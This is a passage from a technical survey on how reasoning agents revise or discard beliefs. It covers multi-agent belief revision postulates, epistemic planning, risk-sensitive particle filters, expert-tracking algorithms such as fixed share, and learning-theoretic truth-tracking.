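When one agent's beliefs change, other agents' beliefs may stay the same. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) gives an example in which two agents both believe p, and each believes that the other does. One of them then adds the belief that p is false. To keep the agents' beliefs separate, the update makes a copy of the model for the first agent and removes that agent's links to worlds where p is true, which leaves it with no links. The second agent's links still lead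 into the original model, so it continues to believe p and to think that the first agent does too.

An agent that models other agents therefore has to check each agent's links to detect inconsistent beliefs, not just whether any worlds are left. It may also have to check those links at worlds that other agents consider possible, because one agent can believe that another's beliefs are inconsistent.

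A plausibility order avoids Alice's problem if she has kept the open world. Bob's announcement then moves that world above the locked one, and she believes the door is open. She needs a different repair if she has no ranking or has deleted the open world.

### Adding a possibility back

Plausibility orders have their own limitation in modelling suspended judgement. Suppose Alice ranks "locked" above "open", then suspends judgement when Bob says only that the door might be open. Belardinelli and Zhang prove that no plausibility update can produce this result. The product update ranks pairs of worlds and events by their events first, and uses the earlier ranking of worlds only to break ties. A locked world and an open one can therefore never be equally plausible, so Alice's most plausible worlds after any update are either all locked or all open. The same limitation applies to Andersen's agent,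 which uses the same rule.

Belardinelli and Zhang instead add links to an ordinary Kripke model. They call an announcement that φ might be false a "hedged" announcement. If Rₐ(w) is the set of worlds that agent a considers possible at w, the new set is

Rₐ(w) ∪ {v : φ is false in v}, if a believes φ at w

Rₐ(w), otherwise

Alice believed that the door was locked, so she gains a link to the world where it was open and suspends judgement. Someone who was already unsure would not change her beliefs. If Bob then states outright that the door was open, the standard update removes the locked world and leaves Alice with the open one. She has given up the old belief before adding the new one, a procedure logicians call the Levi identity.

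The definition adds every world in which φ is false, however far-fetched. If Alice also believes that her laptop is on her desk, and the model includes a world in which the door is open and the laptop is gone, Bob's cautious remark makes her doubt both beliefs. An agent with a plausibility order could add only the most plausible worlds in which the door is open. The definition avoids the limitation on ties but lacks the guidance of a ranking.

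Belardinelli and Zhang give a complete set of axioms for these announcements. They also show that an announcement can make itself false. If Bob tells Alice that she might wrongly believe her door is locked, he may be right when he speaks, but she then stops believing this, which makes his statement false. Statements built only from basic facts, their negations, "and", "or" and claims that an agent considers something possible cannot make themselves false.

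A discarding agent's main difficulty is that the new links can lead only to worlds still in the model. If Alice has deleted every world in which the door is open, the operation can help her only if another agent's beliefs have kept such a world in the model. Otherwise, it changes nothing until she regenerates one, for example by replaying her history.

### Revising one agent's beliefs and leaving the others alone

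Thielscher and Son study what a good multi-agent revision should achieve. They revise a model by statements of the form "agent a believes φ", where φ concerns only facts about the world. They adapt the AGM postulates into nine postulates, mostly by comparing what each agent believes about facts and ignoring what agents believe about each other. They split Consistency into two postulates, one requiring that the revising agent end up with consistent beliefs and the other that any other agent whose beliefs were consistent remain consistent.

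Their simplest method satisfies all nine. If the new belief is consistent with the agent's existing beliefs, the method adds it. Otherwise, the method first replaces the whole model with one in which nobody believes anything about the world except logical truths, and then adds the new belief. This is a multi-agent form of full-meet revision.

Suppose the shopper and the seller both believe that the card reader works, and only the shopper sees it display a fatal error. Under this method, the seller also stops believing that the reader works, although he has seen nothing. He also loses his beliefs about what his records cost. If something unrelated then surprises him, the model starts over again and the shopper forgets about the error. The postulates permit this because they barely constrain which of the other agents' beliefs should survive a surprise.

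Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates for repeated revision, which Thielscher and Son also adapt. Full-meet revision satisfies three of them but fails the one requiring that a revision not affect the final beliefs if the next revision contradicts it. If the shopper learns that the reader is broken and then that it works after all, she should believe what she would have believed on hearing only the second report. Under full-meet revision, both reports erase everyone's other beliefs.

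Two more refined methods use event models and leave the other agents' beliefs about the world unchanged. If the news is compatible with the agent's beliefs, the first method removes the worlds that don't fit the news. If the news contradicts those beliefs, it changes each world the agent considers possible just enough to make the news true, much as imaging moves belief to the nearest world. The second method always changes the worlds in this way. Thielscher and Son claim that the first method satisfies the nine AGM-style postulates and that the second satisfies both these and the postulates for repeated revision.

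Both claims appear too strong. Suppose the shopper thinks that her friends Mia and Tom are either both in town or both away, and then learns that Mia is in town. Vacuity requires her to conclude that Tom is in town too. The method that always changes worlds turns "both away" into "Mia in town, Tom away", so she has no view about whether Tom is in town.

The other method handles this case correctly but fails in a related one. Suppose the shopper also believes, wrongly, that the market is closed. If she learns that it is open and then adds the belief that Mia is in town, she concludes that Tom is in town. If she learns both facts at once, the news contradicts her beliefs, so the method changes both of her worlds and she can't conclude whether Tom is in town. Subexpansion requires her to conclude that he is in this case too.

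The more selective method also prevents an agent from becoming inconsistent, but it can't restore consistency to an agent that has already lost it. The method works by changing the worlds an agent considers possible, and an inconsistent agent considers none possible. Full-meet revision does restore such an agent's consistency, but it discards every agent's other beliefs.

For a single revision, a designer can satisfy the nine postulates by applying any ordinary AGM method to the agent that receives the news and leaving everyone else's beliefs alone. This works because the postulates compare only beliefs about facts. The agent still needs a plausibility order, which a discarding agent may have lost. The designer also has to decide what happens to nested beliefs, such as what the seller thinks the shopper believes. Thielscher and Son leave postulates for nested beliefs to future work.

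### Recording who is watching

*Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision* (Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin, 2024) presents a planning method that doesn't use Kripke models. For each agent and each fact, the method records whether the agent has a true belief about the fact and whether it has a "mere" belief, meaning one that isn't knowledge. The combinations give four attitudes, which the table illustrates with the Sally–Anne task, a test of whether children understand false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box.

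| Attitude | True belief | Mere belief | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | yes | no | Sally sees the marble in the basket |
| Lucky belief | yes | yes | Sally has left, and the marble is still in the basket |
| False belief | no | yes | Anne has moved the marble to the box |
| No belief | no | no | Someone has never seen where the marble is |

Knowledge comes only from observation, which is always reliable. An agent that stops watching a fact keeps its last belief about it. If the fact then changes, the belief goes from true by luck to false, or the reverse. When the agent watches the fact again, the program marks its belief as true and as knowledge. Sally can therefore correct her mistake without a plausibility order or a stored alternative, and she always has at least one possible world left.

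The same rules apply to beliefs about other agents' beliefs. In a harder version of the Sally-Anne task, Sally secretly watches through a window while Anne moves the marble from the basket to the box. Sally knows the marble is in the box, but Anne believes that Sally still thinks it is in the basket. If Anne then notices Sally at the window, and they both start observing the marble and each other's beliefs about it, Anne corrects her belief about what Sally thinks.

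This works because seeing a fact settles whether it is true, but not how it came about. If a bicycle owner sees an empty rack, the program corrects her belief about where the bicycle is but leaves her belief about thieves unchanged. An agent that revised its beliefs by plausibility would at least choose an explanation. Like the agent that stores only literals, the program also can't represent a belief that one of two things happened.

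Engesser and colleagues also point out a problem with recording true and mere beliefs separately. In the program, if Anne can see that Sally isn't watching the marble, she automatically knows whether Sally's belief is true by luck, false or absent, so the program can't represent Anne seeing that Sally has turned away but having no idea what Sally believes.

### Questioning what the other agent takes for granted

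Sometimes no possibility in the original model explains another agent's behaviour. Cignarale and Kuznets illustrate this with a puzzle. Two agents, a and b, each receive a natural number, and both know that the numbers are consecutive. Agent a has 1 and agent b has 2. They may say only whether they know each other's number.

Normally, a first says that he doesn't know b's number, which could be 0 or 2. Agent b doesn't know a's number either, since it could be 1 or 3. When she says so, a can rule out 0, because an agent holding 0 would know that the other number was 1. He now knows that she has 2, and when he tells her that he knows her number, she can work out that he has 1.

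Suppose that a learned that the natural numbers start at 1, while b learned that they start at 0, and neither knows about the difference. Agent a immediately says that he knows b's number. To b, who has 2, this is impossible. If a had 1, he would be unsure whether she had 0 or 2, and if he had 3, whether she had 2 or 4. A standard update leaves her with no possibilities. In many systems designed to tolerate faults, she would then treat a, herself or both as completely unreliable, and the puzzle would have no solution.

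A person in b's place might realise that a doesn't count 0 as a natural number. His remark then makes sense only if he has 1, so b also learns his number. Cignarale and Kuznets call this an a priori belief update, because b changes an assumption she brought to the puzzle.

Such a change can be made private using the agent's "submodel", which contains the worlds that the agent considers possible and every world reachable from those through any chain of agents' links. The submodel therefore includes what the agent thinks others believe, what it thinks they believe about one another, and so on. It need not contain the real world. After an a priori update, the agent's submodel no longer overlaps with anyone else's, so the others don't notice the change.

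This repair can reach possibilities that replaying a history cannot, since b's starting model contained no world in which a had learned a different definition. But b has to come up with the new assumption herself, and many assumptions might fit. Cignarale and Kuznets offer heuristics for finding one, but say the process remains highly non-deterministic. Privacy can also cause the next misunderstanding, because a won't know that b has changed her mind about how he reasons unless she tells him.

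### Limiting depth instead of plausibility

An agent can also save effort by ignoring deeply nested beliefs, whether or not they are plausible. Andersen suggests investigating whether this could keep a search for a multi-agent plan from running forever, but doesn't prove that it would. The proof that such a search may never end relies on models with ever longer chains of worlds, linked alternately by what two agents consider possible. If the goal mentions beliefs nested at most k deep, worlds more than k steps from those that might be actual can't affect whether the goal is true. Removing those worlds would limit the size of the model.

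An agent with a depth limit discards only distant worlds, so it never discards the actual world, which is zero steps away from itself. This is a clear advantage over a plausibility limit. In any one state, the agent can also still correctly answer every question about beliefs nested up to the limit. It may misjudge someone who reasons more deeply than that, as the shopper did when she deleted the world in which the seller had switched off his reader. With a plausibility limit, she could be wrong about whether the reader was on.

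The guarantee weakens as the agent acts, because an action's effect on the facts can depend on what someone believes. The seller hands over the records only if he believes that the shopper has paid, so whether she ends up with them depends on his belief in the previous state. After three actions that each depend on somebody's beliefs, a plain fact may depend on beliefs that were nested three deep at the start. The depth limit must therefore allow for the actions in the plan as well as the goal, and Andersen accepts that his suggestion would require some assumptions about the available events.

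Engesser and colleagues set a fixed limit of two levels of nested beliefs. With this limit and their ban on "and" and "or" inside beliefs, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, the same as for an agent that knows the current state and the exact effect of each action. Neither they nor Andersen reports running times, so their work doesn't show how much time a depth limit saves in practice.

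### Storing what everyone believes

Memory is a bigger problem when an agent models others, because revision can enlarge the model. Thielscher and Son's method adds a belief by copying the whole model and creating one new world, so a model with m worlds grows to 2m + 1. Ten such additions turn 2 worlds into 3,071. A program can remove worlds that no links reach and merge duplicates, but it still needs separate worlds for what the shopper believes and what the seller wrongly thinks she believes.

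Storing a complete lack of opinion takes an especially large amount of memory. Full-meet revision starts afresh from a model that contains a world for every combination of basic facts, and each agent has a link from every world to every world. With twenty facts, a program that lists every link must store about 1.1 trillion per agent.

A belief base lists the sentences that each agent explicitly believes, and the program infers the rest. An agent with no opinions has an empty list, however many facts there are. As with a single agent, this saves memory but requires more inference. However, Engesser and colleagues note that one action language of this kind, by Lorini and Romero, cannot represent false beliefs about what another agent is observing. It can model Sally's mistake about the marble, but not Anne's mistake about what Sally observes at the window.

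The program that records true and mere beliefs is also compact. For two agents and nesting up to two levels, it needs 13 yes-or-no entries for each fact, or 260 for twenty facts. For ten agents and the same twenty facts, it needs 7,620. It can represent Anne's mistake, but it is this small because it leaves out some kinds of belief. When the shopper's card fails, for example, the seller should believe "either the reader is broken or her account is empty", and the program leaves out beliefs of this kind.

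## When does discarding pay, and which possibilities should be kept?

Andersen points out that a full-tracking agent does more computation at every step but never has to rebuild its model. A discarding agent spends less computing time on planning and updating, but needs extra time when it has to revise. He thinks a very unlucky agent may do best to track everything, but he prefers the discarding agent if its expectations usually match how the world behaves. If they were wrong more often than right, he says, revision would take more time than discarding saved.

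### The break-even surprise rate

"More often right than wrong" is only a rough guide, because the threshold depends on how much a revision costs. Suppose the full-tracking agent spends F on each step, the discarding agent spends D, and each revision costs the discarding agent a further R. If a fraction p of its steps end in the empty model, it spends D + pR per step on average. Discarding is therefore cheaper when

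pR < F − D

In an example with invented numbers, full tracking takes 100 units of work per step, discarding takes 10, and each revision takes 500. Discarding saves 90 units per step before revisions, so it reduces total work as long as the surprise rate is below 90/500, or 0.18. An agent whose expectations hold at 80% of its steps would average 110 units per step, more than the full-tracking agent, even though it is usually right. But if a revision took only 80 units, discarding would take less work than full tracking even if every step brought a surprise.

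The same reasoning helps to decide how many levels of worlds to keep. Adding a level raises D and lowers p. If an extra level cut the surprise rate from 0.10 to 0.04, it would reduce revision work by 30 per step, and the agent should keep that level if storing and updating it takes less work than that.

The rule uses the rate of surprises, which can be lower than the rate of mistakes. A silent error triggers no revision, so the agent appears to need little computation, and a designer who estimated p from a log of empty models would underestimate how often the agent is wrong. The rule also accounts only for time. If the full-tracking agent's worlds don't fit in memory, it cannot run at any surprise rate.

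### When the history keeps growing

For Andersen's agent, the cost of a revision isn't fixed, because the agent replays its whole history. Suppose, again as an illustration, that each surprise makes it try five restriction sequences, and that each sequence costs 10 per recorded step. After t steps, a revision costs 50t. If surprises occur at a rate of 0.02, revisions cost t per step on average, and the agent's total expected cost per step is

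10 + 0.02 × 50t = 10 + t

This passes the full-tracking agent's 100 after step 90. The discarding agent has saved a good deal by then, and its total doesn't catch up with the full-tracking agent's until step 179. Discarding could therefore suit an agent that does short jobs and starts each one with an empty history, even if it would be a poor choice for an agent that runs for months.

Assuming five sequences is probably optimistic. The shopper at the records fair needed seven after only two actions, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the history. But the example also keeps the effort of full tracking fixed at 100, although the number of worlds a full-tracking agent must track may grow as it acts.

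The agent can keep its expected cost at or below 50 per step by saving its current model every 40 steps and deleting everything earlier from its record. But it can then no longer restore anything it discarded before the save. The horizon that Kurien and Nayak proposed for L2 has the same weakness. Saving several levels of the model, rather than only the most plausible worlds, would leave the agent some alternatives.

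A good time for the agent to save is just after an observation that settles many facts. Once the bicycle's owner has seen it at the rack, she can delete her record of the hours before without losing track of it, provided she saw correctly.

An agent with idle time can avoid losing possibilities permanently. Overnight, it could replay the day's history once from its starting model, discard only what the percepts rule out, and save the result as its new starting model. This requires no search because there is only one sequence to try. The replay takes as much computation as full tracking would have during the day, and the result has to fit in memory. It therefore helps an agent that is short of time during the day, but not one that is always short of memory.

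### Possibilities that are expensive to miss

The break-even rule leaves out the harm an agent can do while its beliefs are wrong. In *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters*, Thrun, Langford and Verma give the example of a Space Shuttle, whose engine failures are extremely unlikely, but a program that doesn't track them may lose the mission. They argue that a program should choose which states to track by how probable they are and how much harm missing them would do.

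An ordinary particle filter draws its guesses in proportion to probability alone, so it can easily have none that represents a rare failure. The risk-sensitive filter gives each state x a risk r(x) and draws particles in proportion to

r(x) × p(x | evidence so far)

If an engine had a 0.1% chance of failing, and the risk was 1,000 for a failing engine and 1 for a healthy one, about half of the particles would represent a failure. The proportion of particles would then no longer equal the probability of failure, so an agent that needs that probability would have to divide out the risk.

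The method requires only two changes to an ordinary filter. The first particles come from the initial probabilities multiplied by the risk. After that, a particle that has moved from state x to state x′ receives the weight

(r(x′) / r(x)) × p(reading | x′)

Dividing by r(x) cancels the risk that had already influenced the choice of the old particle.

Thrun and colleagues calculate the risk r(x) of a state x by comparing the expected future cost of being in that state under two conditions. In one, the robot is tracking its state well and takes the best action. In the other, it has lost track, and its actions are a mixture of random ones and the worst possible ones. They allow a small chance of moving from either condition to the other. The risk is the difference between the two costs, so it measures how much the robot gains by tracking a state, not how bad the state is. A disaster that no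 action could prevent or soften would have almost no risk in this sense.

They tested the filter with Pearl, a robot assistant in a home for elderly people in Oakmont, Pennsylvania. Pearl's territory included a crowded dining room with boundaries it was not allowed to cross, because it might hurt somebody. Its sensors could detect obstacles only at a height of 34 centimetres. Using data recorded at dinner time, they "kidnapped" the robot to three places and counted the readings it needed to find itself again. They also counted how often a simple planner that trusted the most likely position would have crossed a boundary. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

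| Measure | Ordinary filter | Risk-sensitive filter |
|---|---|---|
| Readings needed at place A | 120 | 89.3 |
| Readings needed at place B | 301 | 203 |
| Readings needed at place C | 63.2 | 53.2 |
| Boundary violations after a kidnapping | 96.1 | 57.4 |

The new filter used almost the same amount of computation and reduced violations by about 40%. The improvement at place C is less certain because the reported margins overlap. All three places were in the high-risk area, where the filter concentrates its particles. This leaves fewer particles for the rest of the building, so the filter might well recover more slowly there, but the experiment didn't test this.

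A second experiment concerned faults in a planetary rover. One wheel jammed against a rock and later came free, and then a gear broke in another wheel. The risk-sensitive filter identified both faults with almost no error when it had 1,000 particles or more, while the ordinary filter still made errors with 100,000. The difference between the filters was much larger than for Pearl, but Thrun and colleagues caution that the data were simulated and that they had tuned the costs by hand.

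Calculating the risk also takes work before the robot starts. The calculation covers every state, including the unlikely ones. For a machine as complex as Livingstone's spacecraft, a designer would have to estimate the risk for broad groups of states rather than for each state.

Andersen's restriction keeps the top levels of the plausibility order, regardless of the stakes. A designer could add a list of dangerous worlds that the agent must keep until evidence rules them out, but the agent can then end up believing in a dangerous world because it has discarded a more plausible one. Suppose the bicycle's owner keeps w₁, in which the bicycle is at the rack, and w₃, in which a thief has taken it, because a theft would be expensive. She discards w₂, in which the caretaker has moved it. When she sees the empty rack, only w₃ is left, so she believes in a theft, although she had thought w₂ more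 plausible. She doesn't revise this belief, because she still has a world left. An agent with such a list should therefore replay its history when only protected worlds survive, as well as when no worlds do.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Revision restores an agent's beliefs but does not undo changes in the world. Driving the rover's jammed wheel backwards freed it, but when the gear broke, the controller could only adapt to the damage. The two faults produced very similar sensor readings, so a program that had discarded one fault could easily have mistaken it for the other.

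An agent can safely discard a possibility if it would discover its mistake before the mistake caused harm. The woman at the top of the unlit stairwell can discard the possibility that the bulb is broken, because she will see that the stairs are still dark before she goes down. She should keep the possibility that a stair is missing if she would discover it only by falling.

An agent could therefore restore the possibilities it has discarded before it does anything irreversible. If restoring them lowers its utility by 500 and there is a 1% chance that the action would be disastrous, doing so is worthwhile when the disaster would lower its utility by more than 50,000, assuming that restoring them would lead the agent to avoid the disaster.

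Knowing when to check is difficult because an action may look harmless in every world the agent has kept. Andersen's agent could examine the action's complete description, which includes its unlikely events. If one of these is a fall whose precondition is a missing stair, the agent should check, before stepping, whether its starting model and history allow for a missing stair. Reading through an action's events takes far less work than tracking every world, but it protects the agent only from dangers the designer has described.

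### Giving every hypothesis a minimum weight

An agent can also keep all its hypotheses and prevent any of them from becoming too improbable to recover. The method comes from research on prediction with expert advice. An "expert" here is any source of predictions, such as a hypothesis about the world. A learner gives each of n experts a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and combines their predictions accordingly. When it learns the outcome, it updates the weights:

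vᵢ = wᵢe^(−ηℓᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼe^(−ηℓⱼ)

Here wᵢ is the old weight of expert i, ℓᵢ is its loss (how bad its prediction was) and η sets how strongly losses affect the weights. If η is 1 and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the expert gave to the outcome, this update is Bayes' rule.

The weight of an expert that predicts badly shrinks exponentially. If circumstances change and that expert becomes the best one, its weight may take as long to recover as it took to fall. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, address this with the fixed-share algorithm. Robinson and Herbster (2021), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*, give its second step in a simple form, in which the learner takes a fraction α of all the weight and divides it equally:

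new wᵢ = (1 − α)vᵢ + α/n

No weight can then fall below α/n. *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026) notes that setting α to 0 gives the older Hedge algorithm. That algorithm competes only with the single best expert.

Suppose an agent uses the light sensor that is right 80% of the time, starts with no opinion, and receives 21 reports that the light is off. Someone then turns the light on, and every later report is correct. The agent needs 22 reports of "on" before it considers "on" more likely than "off" if it uses Bayes' rule alone, but only three if it uses fixed share with an α of 0.02.

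This speed comes with extra loss when nothing changes, because the learner keeps giving weight to hypotheses that predict poorly. With an α of 0.01 and the logarithmic loss, sharing can increase the total loss over 1,000 predictions by up to about 10 units. A designer should choose α according to how often the truth is likely to change.

The learner's guarantee compares it with the best sequence of experts that anyone could have chosen in hindsight. If that sequence switches expert k times in T predictions, the learner's extra loss is at most

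c[(k + 1) ln n + k ln((T − 1)/k) + k]

where c depends on the type of loss and is 1 for the logarithmic loss. The first term is the price of identifying a good expert in each of the k + 1 periods, and the second is roughly the price of locating the switches. The bound requires no assumption about how the outcomes arise, whereas the break-even rule requires an estimate of the surprise rate. But it adds up losses over a long run and takes each expert's losses as given, so it offers no protection against an action that makes all later outcomes worse.

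To get this exact bound, the designer has to know how many switches to expect when choosing α. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* describes a way to tune α automatically, but the memory it needs grows in proportion to nT. With a fixed α, the algorithm stores one weight per expert and spends a constant time on each weight at every step. This takes little memory or computation for a few dozen possible faults in a machine. If every possible world counts as an expert, however, the agent has to store as many weights as there are worlds. Fixed share therefore helps an agent avoid losing hypotheses it has room to store, but it doesn't relieve the shortage of memory that leads an agent to discard worlds.

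### Remembering what was right before

Fixed share gives the same minimum weight to a hypothesis that was right last week and to one that has never been right. This is wasteful if the truth keeps returning to the same few hypotheses. Yoav Freund asked whether a learner could take advantage of such returns, and Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, gave an efficient method. A "posterior" is the full list of weights just after an update. Their learner mixes the current posterior with all the earlier ones:

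w(t + 1) = Σ γ(q)v(q), summed over q from 0 to t

where v(q) is the posterior after prediction q, v(0) gives every expert the same weight, and the coefficients γ(q) add up to 1. The current posterior gets 1 − α. The earlier ones can divide α equally (the "uniform past"), or the more recent ones can get more, in proportion to 1/(t − q) (the "decaying past"). Giving the whole of α to v(0) produces fixed share.

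Suppose there are 20,000 experts, α is 0.01, and one expert held nearly all the weight in half of the earlier posteriors. The uniform past guarantees that expert a weight of at least about 0.005, while fixed share guarantees only 0.0000005, which is 10,000 times less.

How much memory the learner needs depends on how it stores the past. The table gives the number of weights for 20,000 experts after 1,400 predictions. The last row is for a method Freund suggested, which runs a separate copy of fixed share for every group of m experts, here with m = 3.

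| Method | Weights stored | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | n | 20,000 |
| Uniform past | 2n | 40,000 |
| Decaying past, approximate | on the order of n ln t | roughly 145,000, times a constant |
| Decaying past, exact | nt | 28 million |
| Every group of m experts | m times the number of groups | about 4 trillion |

The uniform past needs so little because the learner can store the average of its earlier posteriors instead of each one.

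Bousquet and Warmuth tested the methods on artificial data of this size. Three experts took turns being the best, in the order 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, with each turn lasting 200 predictions. A learner that never shared weight stayed with expert 1 throughout. Fixed share took about the same time to recover after every switch, while the decaying past recovered faster whenever an earlier expert returned.

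In another test, long periods in which one expert was best alternated with short periods in which a second was best. Fixed share did worse than the learner that never shared, because the short periods ended before it could raise the second expert's weight far enough. With the decaying past, the second expert started each short period with a little more weight than before, and after five of them its weight could recover in time. Memory was a slight disadvantage in a test that began with ten new experts in turn, because the learner reserved some weight for the return of old ones. In all the tests, the uniform past did about as well as the decaying past, so two weights per expert seem to be enough in practice. However, the learners used optimal settings, which a designer wouldn't normally know.

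The guarantees favour memory less clearly than the tests do. When the best sequence uses only m different experts, a simplified bound for the decaying past is

c[m ln n + 2k ln((T − 1)/k) + k ln(m − 1) + k + k ln ln(eT)]

The bound for the decaying past counts the loss from identifying each expert only once, but it counts twice the loss from locating the switches. In the three-expert test, the bound is about 118c, compared with 108c for fixed share, even though the decaying past performed better. With 208 switches among nine experts over 21,000 predictions, it is about 3,147c, compared with 3,238c for fixed share. So the bound improves on the one for fixed share only when the truth returns to old hypotheses many times.

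Robinson and Herbster reduce this extra loss. Under mild conditions on n, they prove a better bound than fixed share's for any number of experts up to the number of switches. Each prediction takes time proportional to n. One version of their method gives every expert its own minimum weight and changes the weights as little as possible to meet those minimums, which suits an investor who pays a fee on every trade. They set the minimums from past performance. A designer could in principle use the same calculation to give a dangerous hypothesis, such as an engine failure, a higher minimum than its record justifies, but their bound would not automatically cover this.

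All these methods list their experts one by one. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan, 2026) considers a learner that chooses d numbers at once from a continuous space. The learner could cover the space with a fine grid and treat each point as an expert. For a broad class of losses called exp-concave, its extra loss would then grow roughly as md + k, but the grid can contain exponentially many points. The known fast methods relearn all d numbers after each switch, and their extra loss grows roughly as dk.

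Assos and colleagues prove that no fast (polynomial-time) method can match the grid, even if the truth alternates between only two points. No such method can guarantee an extra loss that grows much more slowly than k√d. The proof relies on the unproven conjecture that no fast program can reliably detect a small, fully connected group hidden in a certain kind of random network. The result doesn't apply to strongly convex losses, which curve upwards in every direction. With these, relearning adds so little loss that a fast method can do well without remembering anything.

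## Does an agent that discards possibilities still reach the truth?

A learner that tracks experts can keep its total loss low without ever settling on the right hypothesis. A designer may also want an agent that discards possibilities to eventually believe the truth and keep believing it. Formal learning theory studies when an agent can achieve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes the field as the study of how an agent should use its observations to reach correct and informative conclusions.

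### Being right in the end

*Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2019) defines success for an agent that receives an endless stream of observations. The stream is sound if every observation in it is true, and complete if every true observation eventually appears in it. A method "identifies a world in the limit" if, whenever that world is the actual one and the stream is sound and complete, the agent comes to believe in that world alone after finitely many observations and never changes its mind.

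The agent must identify the one actual world, but it has no deadline and need not know when it has succeeded. The owner of a missing bicycle still succeeds if she accepts forty wrong explanations before settling permanently on the right one.

Revision postulates set a different kind of standard, because they restrict what an agent may do at each step. *Iterated belief revision* (2025) contrasts such restrictions with a method's abilities, meaning the belief states it can reach through some sequence of revisions. A method can meet every restriction and still be unable to reach the truth.

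### The caretaker who forgets

A small example due to Baltag and colleagues shows how this happens. Suppose a caretaker wants to know who has a key to the bicycle shed. He considers three worlds:

- u₁: only Mia has a key.
- u₂: only Tom has a key.
- u₃: both have keys.

If he sees someone unlock the door, he learns that this person has a key. He never directly observes that someone lacks one. He ranks u₁ first, then u₂, then u₃. In fact both people have keys, so he will eventually see each of them unlock the door.

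Baltag and colleagues compare three ways of revising. Conditioning deletes every world that doesn't fit the observation. Lexicographic revision moves every world that fits the observation to the top of the plausibility order. Natural revision, which they call minimal revision, moves only the most plausible of those worlds to the top. Liberatore used the last two methods to store plausibility orders.

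| Method | Sees Mia | Then sees Tom | Then sees Mia again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | Only Mia has a key | Both have keys | Both have keys |
| Lexicographic revision | Only Mia has a key | Both have keys | Both have keys |
| Minimal revision | Only Mia has a key | Only Tom has a key | Only Mia has a key |

Under minimal revision, the caretaker can keep changing his mind forever without ever believing the truth. He already believes that Mia has a key when he makes his first observation, so seeing her leaves his ranking unchanged. When Tom appears, the ranking therefore contains no record of the earlier sighting, and u₂ is the most plausible world in which Tom has a key. Lexicographic revision avoids this because seeing Mia moves u₃ above u₂, even though it doesn't change what the caretaker believes at the time.

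Yet minimal revision satisfies all eight AGM postulates, and Darwiche and Pearl's four postulates for repeated revision as well. Chopra, Ghose and Meyer, in *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery*, discuss these four, which concern an agent that receives one piece of news and then another:

- If the later news implies the earlier news, the earlier news makes no difference to the final beliefs.
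- If the later news contradicts the earlier news, the earlier news again makes no difference.
- If the later news alone would have led the agent to believe the earlier news, the agent believes it after receiving both.
- If the later news alone would not have led the agent to reject the earlier news, the agent does not reject it after receiving both.

Chopra and colleagues think the first two are too strong and accept the others. None of the four requires the caretaker to keep his memory of Mia, because "Tom has a key" neither implies nor contradicts "Mia has a key", and if the caretaker had seen only Tom, he would have concluded that Mia had no key.

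Starting with a different ranking would not solve the problem. If he ranks all three worlds equally, he remembers everything, since seeing Mia leaves u₁ and u₃ tied at the top and seeing Tom then leaves u₃. But if only Mia has a key, he will see her at the door for years and never conclude that Tom won't appear. He also never reaches that conclusion if he ranks u₃ above u₁, because every sighting of Mia fits u₃. To predict correctly that Tom will stay away, he has to rank u₁ above u₃. If he also ranks u₂ above u₃, to be equally ready for the case where only Tom has a key, he forgets.

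The philosopher Kevin Kelly named this limitation inductive amnesia. He showed that under some methods designed to change an agent's beliefs as little as possible, the agent cannot both remember the past and predict the future. Kelly (1998) examined methods by Wolfgang Spohn, Boutilier, Darwiche and Pearl, among others, and found that the details of a method greatly affect what an agent can learn with it. Baltag and colleagues trace the weakness of minimal revision to the fact that an observation the agent already expected does not change its ranking, which is also what matters in the shed example.

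### Methods that learn whatever can be learned

For some sets of worlds, no method can identify the actual world, so Baltag and colleagues call a method universal if it can do so whenever any method can. They prove that conditioning and lexicographic revision are universal and that minimal revision isn't. The proof depends on giving the agent a suitable starting order over the worlds.

That order relies on a "tell-tale" for each world, a finite set of observations after which the agent can safely believe in that world. If a different world that fits the tell-tale is actual, some further observation can expose the mistake. For example, a sighting of Mia is a tell-tale for u₁. World u₃ fits it too, but if u₃ is actual, a sighting of Tom will correct the caretaker's belief. The agent ranks each world above every other world that fits that world's tell-tale. (The printed definition reverses this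 ranking, but the proof needs it this way.) Once the agent has seen the whole tell-tale of the actual world, every other world that still fits the observations ranks lower, and no true observation can remove the actual world from the top.

The resulting order may have no most plausible world. Suppose an agent wants to know how many bicycles thieves took from a street, and its informants give only true upper limits, such as "at most nine". The agent should believe the lowest limit it has heard, so it must treat larger numbers as more plausible than smaller ones. Before the first report, then, no number is most plausible. If the agent instead started with a best guess of three and the true number was five, every report would also be consistent with three, so it would never correct its guess.

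Baltag and colleagues prove that no method can be universal if it keeps its beliefs whenever new information agrees with them and starts from an order in which every set of worlds has a most plausible member. Andersen's agent has such an order. This condition on the order matters only when there are infinitely many worlds, because any ranking of finitely many worlds meets it.

The difficulty also disappears if the agent can observe that something is false as easily as that it is true. Conditioning and lexicographic revision then succeed from any order without ties that ranks only finitely many worlds above each world. Each world ranked above the actual one disagrees with it about some observation, so the agent eventually has evidence against all of them. Baltag and colleagues say that minimal revision still isn't universal in this setting, but their four-world example leaves out some of the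 negative observations. With those included, an agent that starts with all four worlds tied would succeed.

The two universal methods, conditioning and lexicographic revision, respond differently to false observations. If someone wrongly tells the caretaker that Tom has no key, conditioning deletes u₃ permanently, while lexicographic revision only moves it down his ranking. When the caretaker later sees Tom at the door, lexicographic revision makes his ranking exactly what it would have been without the false report. Baltag and colleagues prove that lexicographic revision remains universal if the agent can observe negations, the stream contains only finitely many errors, and a true observation eventually corrects each one.

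A noisy sensor doesn't meet these conditions. The light sensor that is right 80% of the time never stops making mistakes, and an agent that revised lexicographically would always believe the sensor's latest reading.

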